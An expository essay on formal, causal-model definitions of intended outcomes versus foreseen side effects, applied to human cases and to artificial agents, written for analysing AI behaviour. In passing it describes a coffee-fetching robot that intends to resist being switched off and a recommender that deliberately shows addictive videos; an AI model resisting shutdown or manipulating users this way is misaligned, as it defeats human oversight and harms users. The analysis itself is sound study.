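# Formal definitions of intended outcomes and foreseen side effects in artificial agents

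## What it means to intend an outcome, and how a causal model represents a choice

An agent intends an outcome when it acts to bring it about, either as an end in itself or as a means to something else. A foreseen side effect is an outcome that the agent expects its action to cause but does not act to bring about. Moral philosophers have made this distinction since the Middle Ages, and criminal courts rely on it. More recently, computer scientists have tried to define it precisely enough to apply to software.

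*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a standard sort of example. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car, which it does. The money is Bob's end, and the loss of the garage is his means. He does not want to lose the garage, but the insurer will pay only if it burns. The loss of the car neither helps nor hurts him. Most people would say that Bob did not intend to destroy the car, and most would also say that he is to blame for destroying it.

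One reason to define intention mathematically is that many of the words people use for bad behaviour by AI systems imply it. Lying, for example, traditionally includes an intention to deceive. Ward and colleagues cite a study of lying in language models that left intention out of its definition, on the grounds that nobody had clearly defined it for such systems. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) approaches the problem from law. Without being told to, a program may learn to do something that would be a crime if a person did it with the required state of mind. A court would then want some way to tell whether the program intended to do it.

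The law distinguishes direct from oblique intent. A person directly intends a result if it is their aim or a means to their aim. They obliquely intend a result they do not aim at if they know it is virtually certain to follow. English law is settled that means count as directly intended. Ashton cites a 1960 case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official even though his further purpose was public-spirited. Bob therefore directly intends the loss of his garage and obliquely intends the loss of Alice's car, though whether oblique intent should count as intent at all is disputed.

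### The doctrine of double effect

The best-known moral rule built on this distinction is the doctrine of double effect: harm may be permissible as a proportionate side effect of a good aim, but not as an end or a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence provided that he intends to save his own life, not to kill, and uses no more force than he needs. Joseph Mangan's formulation of 1949 has four conditions, and an action must meet all of them:

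1. The action is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect.

The version in the *New Catholic Encyclopedia* adds that an agent who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so. It also states the ban on bad means in terms of causal order. The good effect must follow from the action at least as immediately as the bad effect does, where "immediately" refers to position in the causal chain rather than time. This condition is about causation, which is one reason to think causal diagrams might be the right tool here.

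The usual illustration compares a terror bomber, who kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight, with a tactical bomber, who attacks a military target and foresees that civilians will die. Even when the number of deaths and their certainty are equal, defenders of the doctrine of double effect say that only the tactical bomber may go ahead.

The doctrine does not permit every harm that an agent foresees but doesn't aim at. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine on the grounds that she merely foresees the death. Even if the destruction of the car was purely a side effect, the doctrine doesn't excuse Bob, because insurance fraud is not a morally neutral act and a payout is not a serious enough reason to destroy somebody else's car. Nor does the doctrine forbid all intended harm, since surgeons amputate limbs to save lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia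 of Philosophy also describes a secular, less absolute version, on which a justification that suffices for a harm as a side effect might not suffice for the same harm as a means.

Reaching a verdict under any of these versions requires knowing which effects the agent intended, but none of them includes a procedure for finding out.

### Why the older logics of intention leave the question open

AI researchers have had formal theories of intention for decades. The main family, belief-desire-intention or BDI logics, grew out of the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, who treated intentions as partial plans that an agent commits itself to carrying out. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, built intention out of belief and choice. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, lay out the definitions. An agent has a *persistent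 goal* that p if

- it believes that p is not yet true,
- it has chosen futures in which p becomes true later, and
- it will not abandon that choice until it believes either that p has come true or that p never will.

To intend an action is then to have the persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that one was about to do it. (That last bit keeps out things one does by accident.)

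In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) instead treat intention as a primitive of their logic, on a par with belief and goal, and do not define it. The modeller specifies three sets of possible worlds: those the agent believes possible, those that fit its goals and those it has committed itself to realising. The agent intends whatever is true in every world of the third set.

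Cohen and Levesque and Rao and Georgeff both considered a dental patient who intends to have a filling and believes that fillings always bring pain. A logic of intention should not imply that she intends the pain. Cohen and Levesque required every world the agent chooses to be one it believes possible. Rao and Georgeff object that this makes the agent adopt as goals whatever it thinks inevitable. In their own logic, the worlds the patient has committed herself to need not all be worlds she believes possible, so one of them can contain a filling without pain. They prove that this logic does not imply that she intends the pain. *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* concludes that Cohen and Levesque's 1990 logic does not solve all the side-effect problems.

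The dentist proof shows that a patient can be consistently described as intending the filling and not the pain, but a patient can also be consistently described as intending both. The logic does not determine which description fits an actual patient. Whoever writes the model decides that by specifying the worlds. This works when a designer explicitly programs an agent's intentions, but it is of little use for a trained neural network, for which no explicit list of intentions exists.

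Ward and colleagues make roughly this complaint when they say that BDI frameworks usually take intention as a primitive and do not combine easily with statistical learning. Cohen and Levesque are an exception, since they derive intention from choice, but an agent's choices among possible futures seem no easier to identify in a trained network than its intentions. For a trained system, one often has the objective it was optimising, or at least a guess at it, and a set of things it could have done instead. The causal definitions start from these, and their test is whether the agent would still have had reason to act as it did if the outcome had been certain anyway. The test has a definite answer only if "certain anyway" has a definite meaning.

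### Variables, equations and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of others. Here is one for Bob, with equations and numbers invented for illustration. Ward and colleagues tell the story without numbers or a separate variable for the garage. Each variable except U is 1 if the event it represents happens and 0 if it doesn't.

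| Variable | Equation | If Bob lights the fire | If he does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: Bob lights the fire | (Bob's choice) | 1 | 0 |
| G: garage destroyed | G = D | 1 | 0 |
| I: insurance paid | I = G | 1 | 0 |
| C: Alice's car destroyed | C = G | 1 | 0 |
| U: Bob's utility | U = 100·I − 20·G − D | 79 | 0 |

Utility is a number that measures how good a result is for the agent. Bob values the payout at 100 and subtracts 20 for losing the garage and 1 for the effort of lighting the fire. Alice's car does not appear in his utility, so he is indifferent to it and not malicious. Lighting the fire gives him a utility of 100 − 20 − 1 = 79 and doing nothing gives him 0, so he lights it.

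One can draw the model as a graph, with an arrow into each variable from every variable in its equation. The graph has a path from D to G to I to U. Another arrow runs from G to the car, which has no outgoing arrows.

An intervention replaces a variable's equation and leaves the other equations alone. For example, if the insurer goes bankrupt and will pay nobody, I = 0 replaces I = G. If Bob then lights the fire, the garage and the car still burn, and he ends up with −20 − 1 = −21. Learning that no payout occurred is different. In the original model, no payout means that there was no fire, so Alice still has her car. We can't infer a variable's causes from its value in this way when an intervention has set that value, because the intervention removes the variable's dependence on its causes and changes only what lies downstream.

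*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) calls this a hard intervention because it sets the variable to a constant. A soft intervention replaces the variable's rule with a different one, which may have different inputs. For example, if the insurer paid out only when the car burned along with the garage, I = G would become I = G·C. The numbers in the table would stay the same, but the car's burning would now be on the causal path to the payout.

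So far nothing in Bob's world is random. Let W be 1 if the weather is dry, which has probability 0.9, and 0 if it is wet. Suppose that wet weather puts the fire out, so that G = D·W. Nothing else in the model affects the weather, so W just copies a background variable. An assignment of values to all the background variables is called a setting. The setting and Bob's action determine every other value through the equations, so the only randomness is in which setting occurs.

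Settings also let us ask what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. Alice wants to know whether her car would have survived if Bob had left his matches at home. Hammond and colleagues give the standard method. First, we infer the setting from the evidence. Since the car burned, the weather must have been dry. Next, we set D = 0 to represent Bob leaving his matches at home. Finally, we recompute the other variables with the weather still dry, which gives G = 0 and C = 0, so the car would have survived.

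### Putting an agent into the model

A structural causal *influence* model is a structural causal model whose variables are chance variables (the garage, the car, the payout, the weather), decision variables (D) or utility variables (U). It consists of a graph without cycles, an equation for every variable except the decisions, and a probability distribution over the background variables, which are independent of one another.

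The model has no equation for the decision because the agent supplies one by choosing a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Arrows into the decision variable show what the agent can observe. Adding a policy turns the model into an ordinary structural causal model, from which one can compute the agent's expected utility, its average utility over all settings weighted by their probability.

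If Bob can check the weather before he decides, he has four policies:

- Always light the fire: 0.9 × 79 + 0.1 × (−1) = 71.0.
- Light it only when dry: 0.9 × 79 + 0.1 × 0 = 71.1.
- Light it only when wet: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1.
- Never light it: 0.

His best policy is to wait for dry weather. If he can't check the weather, the arrow from W to D disappears and the only policies left are "always" and "never".

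Ward and colleagues allow only one decision variable, but it can represent the choice of a whole policy for a long task, such as playing a video game.

We must also specify whose model this is. Intention is usually judged using the agent's subjective model, which is the model the agent itself believes and may differ from the true one. For example, if Bob believes that Alice has parked on the other side of town, then C = 0 in his model whatever he does. The car still burns, but he did not foresee it.

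### What an action causes

Intending an outcome is different from causing it. The simplest test of causation is the but-for test, which says that an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the action. Bob's fire passes this test because the car would have survived if D = 0.

The but-for test fails when there is a backup. In a variant of the version without weather, Carol stands behind the garage with her own matches and will set it on fire if and only if Bob doesn't. Bob lights the fire and the garage burns, but it would have burned without him, so by the but-for test he did not cause the fire. Carol didn't cause it either, because she never lit her matches, so the test implies that nobody did.

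The definition that Ward and colleagues adapt from Joseph Halpern's book *Actual Causality* (2016) fixes this by allowing us to hold other variables at their actual values. Carol actually lit nothing. If we hold that fixed and remove Bob's fire, the garage stands, so Bob's fire was a cause.

Carol also changes what Bob has reason to do. If he knows about her, he should stay indoors, because she will burn the garage for him, the insurer will pay, and he will get 100 − 20 = 80 instead of 79. If he doesn't know about her, then in his subjective model the garage burns only if he burns it, so he lights the fire as before.

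## Intention defined by an agent's utility: the account of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner

Max Kleiman-Weiner, Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues turned the "certain anyway" test into a definition of intention in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (2015), a study of how people judge moral dilemmas. They used influence diagrams, which resemble structural causal influence models except that an outcome's equation may contain an element of chance. On their definition, an agent's intention in choosing an action is a minimal set of nodes such that, with those nodes fixed, some other action would have had at least as much expected utility. In the garage story two sets qualify, the fire and the payout, because Bob would stay indoors if either were certain.

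Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, reformulated this idea using structural causal models. They report that their version agrees with the earlier one on the standard examples. Their version separately defines intending an action, intending to affect a variable, and intending that the variable take a particular value.

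All three definitions are relative to an *epistemic state*, which consists of the possibilities the agent considers, a probability for each, and a utility for every combination of values that the variables could take. Each possibility is a causal model together with a setting, so the agent can be unsure about the equations as well as about things like the weather. The expected utility of an action a is then

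EU(a) = Σₛ Pr(s) · u(s; A = a)

where s ranges over the possibilities, A is the action variable, and u(s; A = a) is the agent's utility if it does a in possibility s.

### Intending an action

People do things by accident, so an account of intention has to say when an action was intentional at all. According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent intended its action a if

- it did a,
- it could have done something else, and
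- no alternative had higher expected utility, so that EU(a) ≥ EU(a′) for every available action a′.

Bob's arson qualifies, since 79 is more than 0.

The second condition excludes epileptic seizures. Whether it excludes something done at gunpoint depends on whether the modeller counts refusing as an available action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also apply the condition to a case from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which a climber realises that he could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion, and the thought upsets him so much that he loses his grip. They argue that he had no alternative at that moment, so he did not let go intentionally, even if he would have chosen to let go had he stayed calm.

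Roderick Chisholm's example of a murderous nephew tests the third condition. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis had no reason to think the pedestrian was his uncle and would have preferred not to run over a stranger, so he did not intend to run the man over. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that he did not intend the death either.

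### Intending to affect a variable

To find out what an agent was trying to achieve, we compare its action a with a *reference set* of alternatives, written REF(a). Bob has only one alternative, which is to leave the matches alone. For each alternative a′ we need its expected utility when certain variables, Y, take the values that a would have given them:

EU(a′ with Y fixed) = Σₛ Pr(s) · u(s; A = a′, Y = yₛ)

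Here yₛ is the value Y would have had in possibility s if the agent had done a. The equations determine the remaining variables, with a′ as the action.

An agent *intends to affect* X by doing a if X belongs to some set of variables Y such that

- (a) EU(a) ≤ EU(a′ with Y fixed) for at least one a′ in REF(a), and
- (b) for every smaller set Z contained in Y, including the empty set, EU(a) > EU(a′ with Z fixed) for every a′ in REF(a).

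Condition (a) requires that some alternative be at least as good as the action a once the variables in Y are guaranteed to take the values they would have had under a. Condition (b) requires Y to be minimal, so no proper subset of Y satisfies condition (a).

Lighting the fire gives Bob 79. This is what he gets by not lighting it, with various outcomes fixed as the fire would have left them:

| Fixed | Bob's utility if he does not light the fire | At least 79? |
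|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| I: insurance paid | 100 | Yes |
| G: garage destroyed | 100 − 20 = 80 | Yes |
| C: car destroyed | 0 | No |
| C and I | 100 | Yes, but I is enough alone |

So Bob intends to affect the payout and the garage, but not the car. The garage passes the test by only one unit, which is the effort Carol would have saved him.

The last row shows why condition (b) has to cover every smaller set. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, restates the condition to cover only the smaller sets that contain X. For the pair of car and payout, the only such set is the car by itself, which fails. Under this version, the pair would therefore count as minimal, and Bob would intend to affect Alice's car.

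When chance is involved, fixing an outcome means giving it the value it would have had if the agent had taken the action, which may not be 1. Suppose again that the weather is wet with probability 0.1, that wet weather puts the fire out, and that Bob can't check the weather first. Lighting the fire is worth 71 on average. Fixing G now means that the garage burns in dry weather and stands in wet weather. If Bob then does nothing, he gets 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 72. With the payout fixed in the same way he gets 0.9 × 100 = 90, and with the car fixed he gets 0. The verdicts are the same as before.

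### Outcomes that matter together

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix sets of outcomes rather than one outcome at a time, and they explain why with another story. A man called Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is about to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, and going to jail is worth −200. They do not give the probability of jail, but if it is one in ten, planting the bomb is worth 100 − 20 = 80.

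If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would get 100 by staying at home, which is more than 80. If Sibella were going to die anyway, he would get nothing by staying at home and would still plant the bomb. He therefore intends to affect whether Rufus dies, and Sibella's death is a side effect.

Now suppose that Louis wants both of them dead and values each death at 50. Planting the bomb is still worth 80. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would get only 50 by staying at home, so he would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella. Likewise, he would plant it to kill Rufus if Sibella were certain to die. If we tested one death at a time, we would conclude that he intended neither. But if both deaths were certain, he would get 100 by staying at home, so he would not plant the bomb. No smaller set of deaths would change his decision, so he intends to affect both.

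The trolley problem gives a similar result. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. If the agent's utility is minus the number of deaths, pulling the lever is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth −5. If the five were certain to survive either way, doing nothing would be worth 0, which is better than pulling the lever, so the agent intends to save them. If the man were certain to die either way, doing nothing would be worth −6, which is still worse than pulling the lever, so his death is a side effect. But suppose the man is about to blow up ten other people. Doing nothing is now worth −15, or −10 if the five are certain to survive, −6 if the man is certain to die, and −1 if both are certain. Doing nothing is as good as pulling the lever only when both are certain, so the agent now intends the man's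 death as well as the rescue of the five.

Minimality can also exclude too much. Suppose the insurer pays only if the car burns along with the garage, so that I = G·C. Bob now needs the car to burn, so one would expect its destruction to count as a means, but the definition implies that he still does not intend it. Fixing the car alone does not secure the payout. Fixing the garage alone does, because the fire spreads from there to the car. Any set that includes the car and works therefore contains a smaller set that also works. If Bob's match set fire to the car directly, so that C = D, fixing the garage alone would leave the car unburnt, so Bob would need both and would intend both. It is hard to see why how the fire reaches the car should affect what he intends.

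The risks of an action can affect what an agent intends just as oddly. Suppose Louis values Rufus's death at 90 and Sibella's at 10. If he runs no risk of jail, the bomb is worth 100 to him. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, staying at home would be worth only 90. Both deaths would have to be certain for Louis to stay at home, so he intends both. If a one-in-ten risk of jail lowers the bomb's value to 80, the certainty of Rufus's death alone would keep him at home. Sibella's death is then a side effect, although Louis wants it as much as before.

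### From variables to outcomes

A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer is trying to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies during the operation, the surgeon did not intend that. We therefore need a further definition to distinguish the value the agent was aiming at from the other values the variable might take.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an agent *intends to bring about* X = x by doing a if

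- (a) it intends to affect X by doing a,
- (b) it considers X = x a possible result of a, and
- (c) no other value x* that it considers a possible result of a would be better for it: Σₛ Pr(s) · u(s; X = x) ≥ Σₛ Pr(s) · u(s; X = x*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patient will die without the operation and has a 30 per cent chance of being cured with it. A cure is worth 100 to the surgeon, a death is worth 0, and the effort of operating subtracts 1, so operating is worth 30 − 1 = 29. If the patient would fare exactly the same without the operation as with it, not operating would be worth 30, so the surgeon intends to affect whether he lives. The operation can end in cure or death, and she intends the cure because she prefers it. In the version of the garage story with weather, the fire may or may not destroy the garage, and the garage's destruction is worth 80 more to Bob than its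 survival, so he intends its destruction.

Under this definition, an agent can intend an outcome that does not occur. As Ashton points out, this fits a legal system that punishes failed attempts, and it suits a program that has to check its plans for bad intentions before it acts.

Under condition (c), an agent intends only the best possible outcome, so someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the jackpot but not a smaller prize. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that this sounds wrong. When success is unlikely, they would rather say that the ticket buyer or the surgeon *hopes* for the result, and they suggest that one can hope for any reasonably good outcome as well as the best one. Ashton notes that in law, by contrast, direct intent does not depend on how likely the result was, so a poor marksman who aims to kill intends to kill.

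### Which alternatives to compare

The influence-diagram account compares the agent's choice with every other available action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow a smaller reference set of actions because of cases like that of Daniel, a philanthropist choosing between two programmes. The first would support 5 schools and 4 clinics, and the second 2 schools and 5 clinics. Daniel gets 1 unit of utility for each school or clinic and loses 1 for the overhead of either programme. Doing nothing is worth 0. He chooses the first programme, which is worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8.

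| Fixed as under the first programme | Second programme | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 + 5 − 1 = 6 | 0 |
| 5 schools | 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 | 5 |
| 4 clinics | 2 + 4 − 1 = 5 | 4 |
| Both | 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 | 9 |

If both alternatives are in the reference set, fixing the schools is enough, because Daniel could then switch to the second programme and get 9, but fixing the clinics is not. So he intends to support schools but not clinics, though he cares about them equally. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, fixing schools or clinics alone is not enough (5 and 4 are both less than 8), but fixing both is, because together they are worth 9. He then intends to support both, which is the answer Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want.

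In defence of the larger set, Daniel did choose the first programme over the second because of the schools, since it supports fewer clinics, so I don't think the first answer is simply a mistake. The choice of reference set determines whether we are explaining why he chose this programme over the other one or why he supported any programme at all. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example of a choice between jobs illustrates this. Both jobs pay $1,000, which gives the agent a utility of 5. The first would also impress his girlfriend, which adds 3, and the second would please his parents, which adds 2. Working lowers his utility by 1, so he takes the first job, with a total of 7, over the second, with 6. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. If the alternative is the second job, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would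 have had the money either way.

Sometimes the set of alternatives has to include more than doing nothing. An agent can either save Tom and Jim, which will ruin his new shoes, or save George and keep his shoes clean. He assigns a utility of 10 to each life and 10.5 to the shoes, and the trouble of either rescue subtracts 1. Saving Tom and Jim has a utility of 20 − 10.5 − 1 = 8.5, and saving George has a utility of 10 − 1 = 9, so he saves George. Compared with doing nothing, he intends only that George live. Comparing his choice with saving Tom and Jim shows that he also intended to protect his shoes, because if they were safe in any case, that rescue would have a utility of 19 and he would have preferred it.

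Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner anticipate the complaint that a free choice of reference set makes the definition ad hoc. They answer that people often do compare an action with a natural default, such as doing nothing or doing what everyone expected, and that the socially or morally best action is another reasonable comparison. A large set is also expensive to compute with. A default can't serve as the whole reference set when the agent chose the default, since an action is not in its own reference set. And they accept that people may disagree about which alternatives belong in the set, just as they may disagree about which variables belong in the model. (The choice of variables decides, for example, whether an agent intends a death in the "loop" version of the trolley problem.)

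### Ties and imperfect agents

The minimality condition has a consequence that is easy to overlook. The empty set is smaller than any other set. Applied to it, condition (b) becomes

EU(a) > EU(a′) for every a′ in REF(a).

An agent can therefore intend to affect something only if its action was strictly better than every alternative in the reference set. If some alternative was at least as good, it was already attractive without any guaranteed outcomes, so the only minimal set of outcomes is the empty one and the agent intends to affect nothing.

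If the shoes are worth 10 instead of 10.5, for instance, saving Tom and Jim is worth 9, the same as saving George. When the reference set includes saving Tom and Jim, the agent who saves George intends neither to keep his shoes clean nor for George to live. He still saves George intentionally, because an intentional action only has to be at least as good as the others.

This result is welcome when the action really was an accident. Louis got less utility from running over the pedestrian than he would have from staying on the road, and he had no aim in doing it. But the definition treats a slightly inefficient plan in the same way. Suppose Bob can check the weather but does not bother to, and lights the fire regardless. This policy is worth 71.0, while lighting the fire only when it is dry is worth 71.1. If the reference set contains both of his other sensible policies, waiting for dry weather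 and never lighting the fire, then under the definition he intends nothing, not even to get the 100 units of insurance money for which he burned down his garage.

Trained systems are usually in Bob's position. A policy that a program has learned for a long task is almost never the best possible one, because some small change would almost certainly score a little higher. By this definition, if the policy is compared with all the others the program could have followed, the program intends nothing, however consistently it pursues its goal.

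Exempting the empty set from condition (b) would make things worse, because Bob would then count as intending to affect Alice's car. If the car is held in the state Bob's fire would have left it in, waiting for dry weather is still worth 71.1, because the car makes no difference to Bob. That is more than 71.0, so the car alone would satisfy both conditions.

A smaller reference set solves the problem in this case. If we compare Bob's policy only with never lighting the fire, the payout passes with 90 against 71, the garage passes with 72, and the car fails with 0. An imperfect agent can have intentions relative to a default as long as it does better than that default. We can often reasonably assume this of a trained program, and the analyst does not have to search for all the policies that might have been better.

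But the default is sometimes the wrong comparison. We had to compare saving George with saving Tom and Jim to find out about the shoes, and this worked only because the agent's choice had the higher utility for him, by only half a unit. Alternatives that reveal this sort of motive are often ones the agent narrowly rejected. If the agent is imperfect, some of them will have been better than what it did, and if the set includes even one of those, the definition implies that the agent intended nothing. An analyst could leave out exactly those alternatives, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's reasons for restricting the set do not support doing so.

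The restricted test also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, because it uses utilities to predict what the agent would have done if an outcome had been guaranteed. For an agent that does not maximise expected utility, it may be better to look at how its behaviour actually changes. Compagno and Zennaro (2026) propose something like this in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*. In their model, an agent sets one variable according to what another would have been without its action, as when someone turns on a heater because the room would otherwise be cold. To find out whether a person smokes for pleasure or for the tar in her lungs, they would intervene on each and see which intervention changes whether she smokes. They explicitly do not require the agent to be rational or its choice to be optimal.

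Their basic definition covers one action and one goal and assumes that the agent knows the true causal graph. For agents that may be mistaken about the graph, they refer readers to Halpern and Friedenberg's *Intents in Actions* (2025) on the agent's epistemic state.

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) describes a different way to handle imperfect policies. Its method computes the policies most and least likely to reach a given outcome and compares the agent's own policy with them. An agent can come close to the maximum probability without reaching it, so a small inefficiency changes the result only slightly.

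### Utilities for worlds that cannot occur

Ashton raises a different objection, using the example of a man who puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. To test whether the man intends the payout, we have to know how much he would value a payout without an explosion, but in the model the insurer pays only if the plane explodes. Ashton asks whether the man should get the utility of the money in a world where he is paid without an explosion and, if so, whether the utility function has causal information built into it.

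The garage shows how much depends on this. Bob's utility was 100·I − 20·G − D. Replace it with

U = 100·I·G − 20·G − D

so that a payout is worth something to him only if the garage has burned. Within the original model nothing changes. Lighting the fire is still worth 100 − 20 − 1 = 79, and not lighting it is still worth 0. But if we fix the payout and leave the garage standing, Bob now gets 0 instead of 100, and the payout fails the test. Adding the garage to the set doesn't help, because the garage passes alone with 80. According to the definition, this Bob intends to destroy his garage and does not intend to be paid for it.

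The two utility functions agree about everything Bob could bring about, so we can't tell from his behaviour in this situation which is right. For a person, we can appeal to common sense. Nearly everybody would be glad to receive money through a clerical error, and if we imagine such an error, the impossible world becomes merely unlikely. We may have no comparable reason to trust the number that a learned reward function assigns to a combination of events that never occurred in training.

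Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge a broader version of the worry, which is that agents do not come with complete probabilities and utilities, and constructing them takes considerable work. They suggest studying how the definitions behave with sets of probability measures, or with decision rules other than maximising expected utility.

### How hard the test is to compute

Checking whether an action was intentional is easy because it only requires comparing expected utilities. Checking whether an outcome was intended requires a search, since there must *exist* a set Y that satisfies condition (a), and *every* smaller set must fail it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that this makes the problem Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a class of problems that computer scientists generally believe to be harder than NP-complete ones. Deciding whether an action was an actual cause of an outcome has the same structure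 and is known to be in this class.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that few outcomes affect an agent's utility in practice. If Y never needs to contain more than k variables, the computation required grows only as a polynomial of degree k. With 20 outcome variables, there are about a million possible sets, but only 1,350 non-empty sets with three or fewer members.

Limiting the size of Y does not shorten the sum over possibilities. Thirty independent yes-or-no background variables have more than a billion settings, so for a large model one would have to estimate expected utilities from a sample. This could be a problem for means, which often pass the test by a small margin, as Bob's garage does, 72 to 71. Estimating the two figures from separate samples could easily reverse their order. Using the same sampled settings for both avoids this, because with the garage held fixed, Bob is better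 off by exactly 1 in every setting if he leaves the matches alone.

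## Intention as the reason a policy was chosen: the account of Ward and colleagues

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first ask which variable an agent is trying to affect, then treat the best possible value of that variable as the intended one. Ward and colleagues keep the first part but replace the second. On their account, an agent intends an outcome in the settings where that outcome gave it a reason to choose its policy over some alternative. They develop this definition in three steps.

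### From one outcome to outcomes in settings

The first step is the "certain anyway" test from the garage story, which covers means as well as ends. For example, a robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, operate the espresso machine and resist any attempt to switch it off before it has finished. It intends all of these, because if any one were certain to happen anyway, the robot could leave it out of its plan.

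The second step allows for agents with several reasons by testing minimal sets of outcomes, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do. For example, Alice gives money to charity to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, but she would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues count all three benefits as intended, but not the charity newsletter she also gets signed up for, because no minimal set includes it.

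The third step is new. Suppose a spy wants to lead enemy submarines into a minefield, which lies to the east in some settings and to the west in others. He intends the submarines to go east when the mines are in the east and west when the mines are in the west, which is more specific than intending to affect their direction. Suppose his signal sometimes fails to arrive, and a submarine then picks a direction at random. If it picks the minefield, the spy gets what he wanted but did not intentionally cause it, because the submarine would have gone there whatever he had signalled. The set of settings therefore has to be minimal too.

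### Contextual interventions and the full definition

A *contextual intervention* replaces a variable's equation only in a chosen set of settings, w, and leaves it alone in the others. To test an agent's policy π against an alternative π̂, we let the agent follow π̂ and compute each fixed variable Y as follows:

- if the setting is in w, Y takes the value it would have had under π;
- otherwise, Y follows its usual equation, with π̂ as the policy.

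Definition 6 of Ward and colleagues can then be put like this. An agent that follows π *intentionally causes* the outcomes of the variables O in setting e if there is a set of variables Y that contains O, and a set of settings for each variable in Y, such that

1. e is among the settings chosen for every variable in O,
2. for some π̂ in the reference set REF(π), EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂ with each variable in Y fixed in its own settings), and
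3. no smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies the inequality in condition 2.

Each variable has its own set of settings because an agent may want different things in different circumstances. The model is the agent's subjective one. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, which is based on how the agent's policy changes and needs no utility function.

### The recommender

Ward and colleagues' main example is a program that recommends videos. The user likes either comedy or drama, with equal probability, and the program knows which. It can show comedy, drama or something addictive. The user watches if the video matches his taste or is addictive, and the program gets a utility of 1 if he watches and 0 if he doesn't.

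| Policy | Comedy lover | Drama lover | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always addictive | watches | watches | 1 |
| Match the user's taste | watches | watches | 1 |
| Always comedy | watches | does not watch | 0.5 |
| Always the wrong genre | does not watch | does not watch | 0 |

Suppose the program always shows addictive videos. Ward and colleagues conclude that it intentionally causes the user to watch, but they do not say which alternative they have in mind. If the alternative is "always comedy", the calculation goes like this:

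| Settings in which watching is guaranteed | Expected utility of "always comedy" | At least 1? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | No |
| User likes comedy | 0.5 | No |
| User likes drama | 1 | Yes |
| Both | 1 | Yes, but drama is enough alone |

The minimal set contains only the drama setting, so if the alternative is always showing comedy, the program intentionally causes drama lovers to watch, but not comedy lovers, who would have watched anyway. If the alternative is always showing drama, the reverse is true. Both settings are in one minimal set only if the alternative is always showing the wrong genre.

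Matching the user's taste is a harder case because it is exactly as good for the program as addiction, so it satisfies the inequality with nothing guaranteed. If condition 3 means that no smaller set may work for *any* policy in the reference set, then including this policy makes the empty set the only minimal one, and the addictive recommender intends nothing. Condition 3 must therefore mean that no smaller set works for the *same* alternative π̂ that condition 2 picked out. The wording is ambiguous, but the proofs fix one alternative and apply minimality relative to it. On this reading, the program still intends drama lovers to watch, since "always comedy" is in the reference set, and the comparison with the helpful policy adds no intentions. That seems right, because the program had a reason to prefer addictive videos to comedy but no reason to prefer them to videos the user would have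 liked.

The same reading solves some of the problems that large reference sets cause for Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Bob, who does not check the weather, did slightly worse than he could have, but he still intends to get the insurance money when his choice is compared with never lighting the fire. Daniel the philanthropist intends to support both schools and clinics, because both appear in the comparison with doing nothing, even if the rival programme is also in the reference set.

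The choice of reference set can still cause problems. Suppose the set includes Bob lighting the fire and throwing his phone, which is worth 30 to him, into it. This alternative is worth 79 − 30 = 49, but it would be worth 79 if the phone were certain to survive. Bob therefore counts as having intentionally caused his phone to survive when he burned down his garage. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version gives the same result. Including silly alternatives can thus give Bob implausible intentions, but it can't make him intend the loss of Alice's car, because fixing what happens to the car never changes his utility.

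### What an agent intends, it causes

Suppose the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which counts as watching. The program can't make him fall asleep, and when he does, the program gets its utility whatever it shows. Guaranteeing that he "watches" in that setting would not raise the utility of any alternative policy, so no minimal set includes that setting, and the program does not intentionally cause the sleeping user to watch.

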